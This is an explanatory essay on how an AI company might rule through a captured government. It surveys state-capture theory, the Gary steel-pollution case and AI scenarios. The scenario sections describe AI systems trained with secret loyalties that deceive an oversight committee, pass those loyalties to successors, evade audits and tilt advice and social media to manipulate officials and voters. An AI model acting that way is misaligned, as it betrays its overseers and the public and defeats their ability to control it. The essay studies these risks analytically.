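# How an AI company could rule through a captured government instead of replacing it

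## What it means to rule through a captured state

State capture occurs when private actors shape a country's laws and policies to their own advantage, across the whole state rather than in one agency. Economists at the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development developed the concept at the end of the 1990s to describe what powerful businessmen were doing to governments in the former Soviet bloc. People now also use it in debates about artificial intelligence. If one company built AI systems far ahead of everyone else's, it might gain the kind of power that normally belongs to a sovereign state. It could push the government aside, or it could let elections, courts and ministries carry on as before while controlling what they decide.

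Nobody has documented a government that an AI company has captured in this way. The case for taking the idea seriously rests on scenarios, on earlier companies and empires that governed through other people's institutions, and on present governments' reliance on a few suppliers.

### Who signs and who decides

Suppose a president signs an order that advisers drafted and ministries agreed to weeks earlier. The president has formal authority over the order, meaning the legal right to decide. The people who settled its content had effective control, meaning the ability to determine the outcome, regardless of who holds the legal right.

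*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this distinction, using the term "real authority" for effective control. In the model, a principal and a subordinate have to choose a project. The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice might turn out much worse. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e. For example, suppose a president has time to understand one decision in ten, and the staff understands nine in ten. The staff then effectively makes 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the decisions.

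How much the president loses by rubber-stamping depends on how far the two sides want the same things. In Aghion and Tirole's model, α is the share of her best possible payoff, B, that the principal can expect from the subordinate's favorite project. Leaving aside the effort she spends, her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, where E and e are the probabilities that she and the subordinate, respectively, learn what each project would yield. Rubber-stamping is harmless when α is close to 1. As α approaches zero, she loses nearly everything she might have gained, but she still signs because any positive payoff is better than doing nothing. Rubber-stamping is more common when superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when oversight is split among several superiors who must all agree before they intervene.

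None of this amounts to capture. In the model, the principal can always overrule her subordinate once she has learned enough, and a president with a capable staff is not a puppet. Capture would start if the principal could no longer learn enough, or if overruling her subordinate no longer had any effect. AI makes the first easy to imagine. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that knowledge of the most advanced models' strengths and weaknesses is held mainly by the laboratories that build them, which makes the laboratories indispensable partners for states.

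### From lobbying to open replacement

Lobbying is the mildest form of power a company can hold over a government. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) recounts that Google and OpenAI both asked the Trump administration to relax copyright restrictions on the data used to train AI models. Officials could refuse, and copyright holders, many of whom were already suing AI companies, could argue against the change.

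Lobbying turns into regulatory capture when an agency set up to regulate an industry has come to serve it, so the industry can usually expect to get what it asks for. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business and had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. An established industry has good reason to prefer limits on entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. The public pays for these limits, but each voter loses too little to study the matter.

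Stigler had limited evidence for his thesis. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" and tested the idea statistically on only two subjects, truck weight limits and occupational licensing. He found that states with longer railroad hauls had looser truck limits, and inferred that railroads had pressed for strict limits wherever trucks competed with them. But those states may have had looser limits simply because they had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger.

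State capture occurs when private actors extend their control beyond their own regulator to the core functions of the state. A captured aviation board, for example, can make decisions about aviation but cannot appoint judges or rewrite election law. *State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) lists among these core functions the power to change the constitution and the laws, make key appointments, distribute public money, and set the conditions under which the media and civil society work. Dávid-Barrett adds that captors today often disable the courts and auditors that might hold them to account. Her cases include South Africa, where the Guptas, a business group, gained this kind of control with the help of President Jacob Zuma, who wanted protection after earlier scandals.

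Still, the Guptas did not rule South Africa. A judicial commission later investigated the affair, so parts of the state remained out of their reach. To rule effectively, a company would have to get its way on every question it cared about, including war and diplomacy, with nobody in office able to undo the result. The only example for an AI company is fictional. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published one in which the chief executive of the leading company ends up as "a shogun-like figure" beside a president who has legal authority but no power. Chinese diplomats bargain with the executive before the two presidents meet for a handshake.

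A company that openly replaces a government takes over its functions in its own name, by force or by declaring its own authority. Singh and Reuel cite the British East India Company as a private body that had assumed the powers of a state. By the nineteenth century it had a private army and a governing structure and collected taxes. Open replacement gives a company the title of ruler but little more control over decisions than it would have through a captured government. The two kinds of rule differ mostly in what the public can see.

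| Degree of power | What it adds to the one before | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | A request that officials can refuse | AI companies ask for looser copyright rules |
| Regulatory capture | An agency that reliably serves its industry | The Civil Aeronautics Board |
| State capture | Reach into lawmaking, appointments and watchdogs | The Guptas in South Africa |
| Effective rule | The last word on everything that matters to the company | The "shogun" scenario (fiction) |
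| Open replacement | The title and public claim to govern | The East India Company |

A company need not reach these levels in order. An AI developer could conceivably gain great power over a government that depended on its systems without first capturing a regulator, perhaps because no regulator existed.

### Does money have to change hands?

*Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000), the World Bank paper that launched the term "state capture", defined it more narrowly than most people now use it. The paper drew on a 1999 survey of firms in post-communist countries and separated state capture from two similar practices, influence and administrative corruption. A firm engages in state capture when it shapes the rules themselves through private payments to officials and politicians, and has influence when it shapes them without paying. Administrative corruption is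 bribery over how officials apply existing rules.

Kaufmann had encountered administrative corruption himself. Soon after the Soviet Union dissolved, he went to Kyiv to head the World Bank's mission there. He recounts in *State Capture Matters* (2024) that when he needed offices and a residence, a senior official in the real estate ministry offered them if he would promise in writing to pay a bribe of tens of thousands of dollars into a private Viennese bank account. He walked out. The bribe would not have changed any law. A firm that paid members of parliament to write the property law in its favor would have been engaged in a different kind of corruption. Kaufmann describes such firms as "shapers" of the business environment, whereas economists had been used to treating firms as "takers" of it.

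Under a strict reading of these definitions, much of what a dominant AI company might do would count as influence, not capture, because a company that a government cannot do without has little need of bribes. But the concept has broadened over time. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's 2018 submission to the South African inquiry, kept the illicit payment in its definition but argued that capture can often be legal, because the elite that benefits also has a say in what the law forbids. The World Bank's *State Capture Analysis* (2019) goes further and includes any exercise of private power that shapes policy to serve a narrow interest, including through control over resources.

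The wider definition is the one that fits AI companies, but because it doesn't require a bribe, it makes capture hard to distinguish from ordinary political success. Dávid-Barrett repeats a warning from the scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who fault Stigler's followers for assuming that whoever gained from a policy must have arranged it. Policies often have unintended winners. Carpenter and Moss argue that establishing capture requires showing both that the industry meant to divert the policy and how it did so.

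### Three channels and two claims

An AI company that wanted to govern through an existing state would have three channels open to it.

An AI company could steer officials through its staff, who could brief them or take government posts, and through its AI systems, which could draft their papers and rank their options. Aghion and Tirole wrote about hierarchies rather than outside suppliers, but their logic also applies here, since an official who cannot judge a recommendation will tend to accept it.

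An AI company could supply services that the state cannot do without. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), the political scientist Ian Bremmer observes that governments already rely on cloud systems, cybersecurity platforms, data centers and satellites that technology companies control. His main example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. Months later, Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea so it could attack Russian naval forces with drones. Musk refused, and by Bremmer's account even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

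The company could also make the public depend on it. People who work, study and look after their health through one company's systems are likely to resent a government that cuts them off. Singh and Reuel add that users increasingly turn to AI systems instead of search engines for information, which lets the makers of those systems influence how people see history and politics. They also point out that whole economies can depend on technology companies. Technology contributed 17.7 percent of Singapore's output in 2024, and a company that matters so much to a country may be able to deter strict oversight just by threatening to leave.

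These channels influence officials in different ways. Steering works when officials come to believe what the company wants them to. Supplying essential services gives the company power even over officials who see what is happening and want to refuse. Public dependence puts pressure on officials through their voters.

The view that a company would choose to rule through these channels rests on two claims: that a surviving government lends the company a legitimacy it could not claim in its own name, and that leaving the government in place is less risky than openly seizing power. Either claim could be true without the other. Capture might be safer and still bring little legitimacy, for instance if the public found out who was really deciding.

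### Nearby views

Bremmer comes close to this position. In 2021 he described Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as techno-utopians who believed technology could make governments obsolete. By May 2025 he thought they had gone from wanting to escape the state to trying to capture it. He attributes the change partly to AI and other frontier technologies needing state support to scale, and partly to some of the men having grown hostile to democracy. He feared a "hybrid Leviathan", in which public institutions serve a narrow technology elite.

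Bremmer's main example is Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help Donald Trump win the 2024 election and then received sweeping authority over the federal government. Musk's role was far more visible than rule from behind a government, and the president who granted his authority could presumably take it back. Bremmer is also writing about a fusion between the state and a set of wealthy individuals, whereas the view at issue concerns a single dominant company.

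More recently, Bremmer (2026) has instead stressed, in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat*, that almost nobody is governing AI. An industry can go ungoverned without itself governing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) helps distinguish the two. Private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about advanced AI, including what to build, with what safeguards and when to release it. Yet American export controls on advanced chips show that the US government can still restrict who gets the computing power to build such systems. A company that chooses its own release date controls its product, but it controls the state only if it also decides what the government does about the release.

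Singh and Reuel reject the picture of states and AI companies as rivals in a zero-sum contest. They distinguish four modes and give each a case:

- Companies can weaken states. Russian operatives used Meta's platforms to interfere in American elections.
- States can weaken companies. The European Union can fine large platforms up to 6 percent of their annual turnover for breaking its Digital Services Act.
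- Companies can strengthen states. The Chinese developer DeepSeek censors its models' answers to suit the government, and Chinese surveillance systems use its technology.
- States can strengthen companies. The second Trump administration cut back AI rules and promoted Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

A captured state fits awkwardly into Singh and Reuel's framework. A company that ruled through a government would want that government to be strong enough to tax, police and command obedience. The company's help would correctly count as strengthening the state, but that would leave open who was directing the state. Singh and Reuel come close to this problem when they discuss their framework's limits. They note that a company that assists with surveillance may at first add to the state's power but, over time, leave the state dependent on the technology to govern.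 They also cite Coroado, who in 2023 took nearly the same position as the capture view. She did not expect big technology companies to replace states, but thought their wealth might let them "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore" political power.

### What a case has to show

It is easy to claim that a company has captured a government, so a historical or present-day case needs to meet a fairly demanding test. The evidence has to show that the company determined the content of a decision that an official then made with legal authority. Evidence that the company profited from the decision is not enough.

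To distinguish capture from lobbying, we can ask whether the government could have decided otherwise. If officials weighed the alternatives and were free to choose one, the company persuaded them, which is lobbying. The Starlink refusal looks more serious in Bremmer's account, because neither Ukraine nor the Pentagon could get a different answer. But the refusal concerned one company's service in one operation, so it is weak evidence of who controlled the rest of either government's business.

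A government that has lost a decision, or a decade of decisions, may still be able to recover control by changing the law, dismissing the advisers or finding another supplier. When Stigler wrote about airline regulation in 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board had kept new trunk carriers out for more than thirty years, and he gave no reason to expect a change. But Congress had always been able to end the industry's protection, and it deregulated the airlines before the decade was over. Carrigan and Coglianese call this deregulation hard to square with Stigler's theory.

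## Scenarios in which an AI company governs from behind the government

No AI company rules a country today, so the most detailed accounts of how one might do it are stories. Forecasters write them to check whether a chain of events is coherent, though a coherent story can still be very unlikely. A reader who disagrees can point to the step that looks wrong, which is harder to do with a general warning.

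The scenario with the "shogun-like" chief executive comes from *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) by Alex Kastner, a recent mathematics PhD who contributes to the AI Futures Project. It borrows its setting from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group in which an American company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable AI systems, up to Agent-5. *AI 2027* ends either with the AI systems escaping human control or with the government partly nationalizing AI in time and OpenBrain's chief executive becoming one member of a committee. Kastner explores what happens if the chief executive acts before the government does.

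### From chief executive to shogun

By July 2027, OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that are better than any human. Its chief executive founded the company to cure diseases and fix the climate, but he also likes being in charge. He expects officials to realize soon what the company has, and he fears they will nationalize it or regulate it out of existence. Kastner cites Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance after the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose nuclear proliferation.

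In August, as calls for oversight grow, the executive has OpenBrain's AI systems train the next model, Agent-4, to serve him personally while appearing to follow the company's official rules. He has no plan yet to seize power and only wants the option. Every check that might have exposed him fails, largely because the company has long put speed ahead of security.

The government steps in later that year. The president creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives, which now makes OpenBrain's main decisions by vote. The executive keeps a seat but loses his special access to the systems. He has formally lost much of his power, but the committee relies on Agent-4 for advice. When some members consider taking more power for themselves, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It also passes its hidden loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5.

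Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why the committee's authority gives it so little control. In the model, a superior can overrule a subordinate once she has learned enough to judge the proposal, but the committee gets most of its information about Agent-4 from Agent-4 itself.

In early 2028, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, and the executive wants to get rid of them. Agent-5 and the committee urge the government to combine the country's computing power in one project to stay ahead of China. The president invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, and the rivals' computers end up running Agent-5 in what is officially a partnership. The rival executives are suspicious and get permission to audit Agent-5, but the audit finds nothing, and officials dismiss their complaints as envy.

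The president's order is the clearest act of capture in the story, since an official with legal authority makes a decision that the company's system has shaped. Such capture would be hard to prove, because a president worried about China might have signed the same order on honest advice.

Agent-5 then spreads through the economy, the government and the military. It writes speeches and posts for every ambitious person who asks, but writes slightly better ones for the executive and his allies. It also runs the algorithms of most social media sites, or at least writes their code, and tilts them slightly in his favor. A politician close to the executive wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him special adviser. He then replaces the president's other advisers, one by one, with people loyal to himself. His dominance becomes "a joke, then a meme, then a fait accompli" as the public slowly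 learns of it through episodes such as Congress passing a disastrous law and retreating at his urging.

### Why he does not bother with a coup

By this stage, the executive could probably turn the military's autonomous weapons against the government. He could also become president legally. Kastner sketches a route modeled on that of Gerald Ford, who became president in 1974 without winning a national election. The vice president resigns over a scandal, the president nominates the executive as a replacement, and then the president leaves office too.

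Kastner argues that the executive has no reason to stage a military coup, because he already gets the decisions he wants and a coup might cause a lot of needless turmoil and resistance, even with a superintelligence on his side. An earlier draft did end in a coup, but Kastner dropped that ending because he thought an AI that could defeat the army with robots could probably also manage something less heavy-handed.

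This reasoning assumes that the executive's position is secure. A president without power still has a title that the executive's enemies could rally around, as the opponents of Japan's last shogun did with the emperor. Kastner leaves open whether Congress and the president would survive far into the future as beloved figureheads, or whether the executive would tire of the charade and take the president's title as well.

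### Secret loyalty

The plot depends on a secret loyalty. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the term for cases where a model serves a particular person or organization without the knowledge of the people who operate, audit or use it. Someone must have given the model this loyalty on purpose, so an AI system that develops unwanted goals of its own is misaligned but not secretly loyal.

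Kastner draws heavily on Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which compares a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Unlike with a spy, an entire workforce can be derived from one compromised AI system. Forethought distinguishes secret loyalty from open loyalty to a leader, as when a president demands government AI systems that put presidential orders first, and from exclusive access, where a few people can use powerful AI that nobody else has. Kastner's executive starts with exclusive access to an AI system that never refuses him, and uses it to create the secret loyalty.

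Simple versions of secret loyalty already exist. Kwon and colleagues report that developers can train secret loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors who see only a model's outputs can miss them. The closest commercial example may be Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, recounts that in July 2025 Grok 4 was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. If so, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, though a model that did might behave in much the same way. These examples are much simpler than Agent-5, which works out for itself, over years, how best to help its master.

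### What the 2 to 20 percent refers to

Kastner makes four assumptions. The first is that alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, succeeds. The second is that verifying which goals a system has is harder than aligning it, so nobody discovers the plot in progress. The third is that one company in one country has a commanding lead, and the fourth is that its chief executive is hungry for power. Kastner thinks the assumptions about alignment and verification are fairly common at the leading AI companies, but notes that safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about alignment.

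Members of the AI Futures Project guess that there is a 2 to 20 percent chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator, provided that AI systems themselves don't take over. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50 percent likely would halve these figures, to 1 to 10 percent overall.

The range also doesn't estimate the probability of state capture, which could lie above or below it. The range includes executives who seize power openly, so the chance of a dictator who rules through a surviving government must be lower. But it leaves out small groups, which the team says would raise the number if included, and companies that control a government without making anyone a dictator.

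### Ruling through drafts and forecasts

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a less dramatic route to a similar outcome. In its scenario, a company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, follow within months. The US government responds by placing all American AI development under a classified council of officials and AI lab executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers.

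Three of nine seats are too few to win a vote, but by 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. Apex wants to merge with a competitor, Paradox AI, to form a company that would control 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes blocking the merger. Economic models produced for the council then predict that blocking it would lead to economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal "dies quietly." Citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger hear a persuasive case that it serves the national interest. Most of those advisers are weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's own models.

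In this episode, nobody overrules the president, and no official has to be disloyal. A president who believed the forecast would be right to back down. By 2035, the two companies' executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to. Their systems draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options, and their security rules determine what the other members can see.

The Apex systems favor their maker in ways that less advanced models can't detect. 80,000 Hours points out that such a bias could also arise by accident, if nobody thought carefully about how training might skew a system's advice in the company's favor. A government could then lose control of its decisions to the company even if no executive had planned it.

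Hadshar describes an even more ordinary version in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, but political parties increasingly choose their candidates using AI systems built by large technology companies, and the systems are biased toward candidates who approve of those companies. Few people have jobs, so voters pick whoever promises the most generous state benefits. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Voting would no longer matter much, though she does not expect a country like the United States to abolish it.

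### Police and armies with one supplier

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that states will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI can find flaws in important software, so developers need AI to patch them quickly enough. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that AI has made faster and subtler. Eventually, every military would depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries.

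While several companies sell AI systems of similar quality, the state depends on an industry. If one company gets far enough ahead, nobody else's AI can defend against its AI. Cotra's example is having to rely on Claude, Anthropic's model, for protection from Claude. The police and the military would then depend on a single company. If its AI obeyed the company over the chain of command, the government would be like one staffed by foreign double agents. To prevent this, Cotra proposes making companies sell any model they use internally and training models to obey the law instead of the company.

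A government's dependence on the company could give the company power even if its AI had no hidden loyalty. A company that could withdraw a country's defenses would hardly need to deceive officials, because they would know that refusing its demands could leave the country undefended. Musk's refusal to provide Starlink coverage near Crimea is a small real example. Cotra also considers a company that doesn't sell its best AI and instead uses it to develop weapons that threaten the US military, which would be closer to openly replacing the government.

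Military procurement is often slow, which Hadshar finds worrying rather than reassuring. A military with little practice in vetting AI might suddenly rush to adopt it under pressure from a rival. If one supplier dominated, its own systems might also be the only ones good enough to check its product. Adoption is already well under way. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting.

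| Scenario | Channel that does most of the work | Assumption whose removal breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Kastner's OpenBrain | Steering officials through secretly loyal AI advisers | Nobody can verify the AI's goals; one good audit would expose the executive |
| 80,000 Hours' Apex AI | Steering officials through drafts, forecasts and risk assessments | The council has no independent source of analysis |
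| Cotra's single supplier | Essential services, above all policing and defense | One company is far ahead of all others |

Public dependence has a supporting role in the OpenBrain and Apex stories, where it keeps voters from objecting.

### Can nudges move a country?

Some of Kastner's readers doubted that slightly biased media and a little sabotage could put one man in charge of a country. One guessed that such methods could increase the odds of success at most tenfold. If the executive otherwise had a 1 percent chance, that would raise it to about 9 percent, and a 50 percent chance would require a 99-fold increase in the odds. The same reader doubted that TikTok could ever have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power, and thought that the losers would notice any manipulation strong enough to work. But he accepted that an AI with wildly superhuman political skill would probably succeed.

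Kastner replied that a superintelligence could tailor its nudges to each person's emotional triggers, and that social media and disinformation already shape many people's opinions. But changing the views of large groups is different from getting a particular person to do a particular thing. Another reader pointed out that most research on persuasion concerns groups.

The objection seems to weaken the later steps of the story more than the earlier ones. OpenBrain absorbs its rivals before the election, and for that Agent-5 has to convince only the committee and the president, who already fear losing to China. Later, a president would have to keep agreeing for years to lose trusted advisers and let someone else negotiate with foreign powers. That requires lasting influence over one person, who has good reason to resent it.

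### Rivals a few months behind

All three accounts become less plausible if competitors stay close to the leader. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. A gap that small offers little reassurance, because OpenBrain's lead is also only three to six months, and the importance of a lead depends on how much progress fits into it. If AI made research ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace.

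Close rivals would help because a government could use their systems to check the leader's. Dave Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) that someone who corrupts one company's model is unlikely to have corrupted the others. If models from three companies work on the same problem and one has a hidden loyalty, comparing it with the other two should reveal the discrepancy. This would also give Apex's council the second opinion it lacks. Yet Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of the rest, leaving nobody able to check it. 80,000 Hours is less sure, because the feedback from AI improving AI might be weak or die out, which would let the others catch up. Cotra adds that keeping companies level tightens the race, which leaves them less time for safety work.

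The government is a different kind of competitor. A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks partial or full nationalization is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Kastner's scenario includes something close to nationalization. The attempt fails only because the executive acted a few months earlier. In the *AI 2027* ending where the government acts in time, a similar committee keeps the executive in check. Officials who took control of a laboratory before its systems could hide their goals and train their own successors would have a much better chance of succeeding.

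### How would he know it was loyal?

Kastner admits that two of his assumptions are in tension. He assumes that nobody can tell what goals an AI system has, but also that the executive can make sure it has the ones he wants. The tension eases if the failure is institutional, meaning that good tests exist but nobody runs them on the government's behalf. Otherwise, the executive is gambling, because he cannot tell an AI system that loyally helps him to power from one that is using him and will turn on him later. Kastner hopes this risk might deter anyone tempted to try.

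Banerjee also points out that the plotter would want a way to confirm that the loyalty had taken hold, and that defenders might find the same test and use it. Banerjee claims only that this is possible. Training can also have unintended effects. In one experiment, researchers trained models only on insecure computer code, and the models then endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. A model trained to favor one man discreetly might similarly be discovered because it behaved badly in general. So far, however, the narrow loyalties that researchers have deliberately trained have mostly worked as intended.

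The scenario therefore works only if alignment isn't too hard to achieve or too easy to check. If alignment were so hard that the government had to coordinate a slowdown, Kastner expects officials would watch the company closely enough to make a takeover less likely. If alignment were easy to check and someone did so, they would discover the plot.

A company could also gain this kind of power without hiding anything. Kastner notes that an executive might write his own authority into an AI system's rules in vague terms, and that the employees who noticed might be loyal to him or feel unable to object. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a seizure of power that nobody intends. In this scenario, governments come to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic work and start to consult its most advanced internal systems almost as oracles. Important decisions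 gradually move from elected institutions to the company.

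## U.S. Steel in Gary, Indiana, and the three faces of power

A company can influence a government without advanced technology, and perhaps without even saying what it wants. After the Second World War, the neighboring steel cities of Gary and East Chicago, Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which had built Gary and dominated its economy but stayed almost entirely out of the debate.

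Crenson was trying to show that a company had effective control over officials it never visibly instructed. Anyone who claims that a company rules from behind a government has to show the same thing, though control of a state is a much larger matter than smoke control in one city.

### The company that wouldn't take a side

*Power* (Lukes 2021; first edition 1974) recounts Crenson's findings. For a long time nobody in Gary's politics raised air pollution, because U.S. Steel had a reputation for power and people expected it to object. When activists did raise it, they couldn't get the company to take a position. Executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing. One activist later wished there had been a fight, because it might have accomplished something. The issue finally reached the agenda largely because the state or federal government might otherwise have stepped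 in. Even then, U.S. Steel influenced the content of the law without doing anything.

Crenson's explanation relies on anticipated reaction, in which people adjust their behavior to what they expect a powerful party to do. Suppose a council member would like a smoke law but expects U.S. Steel to fight it or move jobs elsewhere. She never proposes it, so there is no record of the company opposing it. East Chicago had several steel companies, so its officials presumably had less to fear from any one of them. The city also lacked Gary's strong party organization.

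Crenson analyzed interviews with political leaders in 51 American cities to see whether the pattern held elsewhere. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where it kept quiet about pollution. Part of the reason is that industry bears the cost of pollution control and will resist it, while each resident gains too little to campaign hard for it. Party machines had little to gain from clean air because they relied on giving specific favors to their supporters and could not reserve clean air for them. Crenson also found that attention to one issue can keep another off the agenda. Cities concerned with business and industrial development, for example, tended to ignore air pollution.

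### Three faces of power

Political scientists had been arguing for a decade about how to find out who has power in a city. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied actual decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. For each decision, he recorded who proposed the winning option, who vetoed others' proposals and whose proposals failed. He counted the people with the largest share of successes as the most influential. Different people prevailed on different subjects, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran New Haven. Scholars call this view pluralism.

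The first face of power is winning open disputes, and Dahl tested for it by counting wins and losses. For years, a researcher using this test in Gary would have found almost no disputes to count. U.S. Steel would have had no victories and might have appeared uninvolved.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a second face of power in a 1962 article. They argued that people also exercise power when they keep an issue from being decided, an outcome known as a non-decision. Someone may stifle a demand before anybody voices it, or block it before it reaches the officials who could act on it. Bachrach and Baratz later added that opponents can also defeat a demand after it has succeeded, when officials come to carry it out. To detect the second face, a researcher looks for grievances that the political system does not take up. If nobody has a grievance, Bachrach and Baratz would presume that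 people agree with the way things are.

Lukes rejects that presumption. He argues that the most effective use of power is to stop people from having grievances by shaping what they believe and want. This is the third face of power. People might accept their position because they can't imagine another or have learned to value the one they have, so their silence wouldn't prove that they had agreed.

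The danger is that a researcher will declare that people who disagree with him don't know their own interests. Lukes tries to avoid this by defining people's real interests as what they themselves would choose if they could choose independently of the power in question. Researchers can therefore look for those interests by watching what people do when that power weakens or when they see a way out. One of Lukes's examples is from India, where Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the caste system, converted in large numbers at various times to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which preached equality and offered some hope of escaping discrimination. Their conversions suggest that they didn't share the values on which outsiders often thought the system rested.

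In a well-known 1980 study, John Gaventa looked for the third face of power in an Appalachian mining valley dominated by a company. He asked why people there rarely complained even though they had many grievances.

Crenson's study lies somewhere between the second face of power and the third. He thought that local institutions could influence "what people choose to care about", which would be the third face. But his best evidence from Gary concerns control of the agenda, which is the second. The activists already wanted cleaner air, and U.S. Steel hardly needed to change anyone's views on pollution.

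### Fear of losing the mill

Anticipated reaction only works if officials have some reason to expect trouble. Charles Lindblom, writing from 1977 onward, pointed to governments' dependence on private investment. If a new rule drives a firm away or makes it invest less, growth and employment suffer. Politicians foresee this and hold back. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen 2019) contrasts this structural power with instrumental power, which companies exercise through deliberate efforts such as lobbying and campaign donations.

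In practice, the two can be hard to separate. Carl Weigand, an air pollution official who dealt with a foul-smelling smelter near Gary in the late 1960s, complained that a company sometimes only had to call city hall and mention that "we could move this operation." Pollution rules would then go unenforced, according to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018). Such a call is a threat, though it takes very little effort, while purely structural power would work without the call.

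Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, found this unspoken fear in Gary's handling of water pollution. Each day, U.S. Steel's Gary mill released more than 600 million gallons of water and about a ton of cyanide into the Grand Calumet River and Lake Michigan. Yet water pollution was not a public issue there until Richard Hatcher campaigned on it for mayor in 1967. Hatcher won and then did almost nothing about it. Officials worried that U.S. Steel might leave if they pressed it, with some reason, because the cost of pollution controls often influenced which old mills companies closed. *Time* later reported that U.S. Steel had shut ten aging furnaces in Gary, saying it could not yet curb their fumes. The closure put 2,500 jobs at risk in a city where unemployment was approaching 15 percent.

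But Greer gives several other reasons for the inaction. The polluted water flowed toward Chicago's water supply and away from Gary's, so residents who cared about the environment focused on the smoke. Hatcher lacked a city council majority in his first term, his aides gave the river a low priority, and city officials knew little about what was in it. U.S. Steel's power therefore explains less of the inaction than the company's size and the city's silence would suggest.

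U.S. Steel's hold on the city also had limits. By the early 1970s, Hatcher's administration was making a serious effort to control the mill's smoke, and a court upheld a strong order from the city's air pollution board. Critics of Lindblom such as David Vogel objected that business doesn't always get what it wants, and researchers now usually treat structural power as varying between countries, firms and periods. Culpepper and Thelen describe a mutual dependence that sometimes, but not always, favors business. U.S. Steel had the country's largest integrated steel complex in Gary, so leaving would have been expensive for the company too.

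### Does silence mean consent?

The pluralists thought the search for hidden power had gone beyond the evidence. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event, infinitely many other things could have happened and didn't, which left it unclear which ones a researcher should study. Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of detecting a goal that residents were pursuing and failing to reach. But if a researcher studied a goal that residents weren't pursuing, an outsider had decided what they ought to want.

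Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, complained that nobody, including the scholars who had introduced the idea, had explicitly researched non-decisions. He also thought that Bachrach and Baratz had made the term too broad to be useful, because their later definition seemed to count every win by a decision-maker as a non-decision. Their study of Baltimore counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as non-decisions, so it is hard to see what a city could have done that would have counted against the theory.

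Wolfinger also raises a more fundamental objection. If a theory predicts that people would protest if left to themselves, and they don't protest, we can't tell from their silence whether someone's power has stopped them or the theory is wrong about what they want.

Anticipated reaction can also work against business. Wolfinger observed New Haven's mayor closely and found him constantly concerned with the next election, so voters influenced him without doing anything either. Wolfinger also cites a researcher who identified a "power structure" of big businessmen in Seattle. Most of them favored a proposed law to weaken unions but were afraid to support it in public, and it failed.

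Lukes replies that power may have been exercised even when that is hard to prove. He also argues that the pluralists face a version of the same problem, because any claim that A has power over B implies a counterfactual about what B would have done otherwise. In an open dispute, the loser has already said what he wanted, which supplies the counterfactual. Where there is no dispute, a researcher has to find it somewhere else and also identify how A prevented it. Crenson found his in East Chicago, where a similar population with similar air pollution got a pollution law thirteen years before Gary did.

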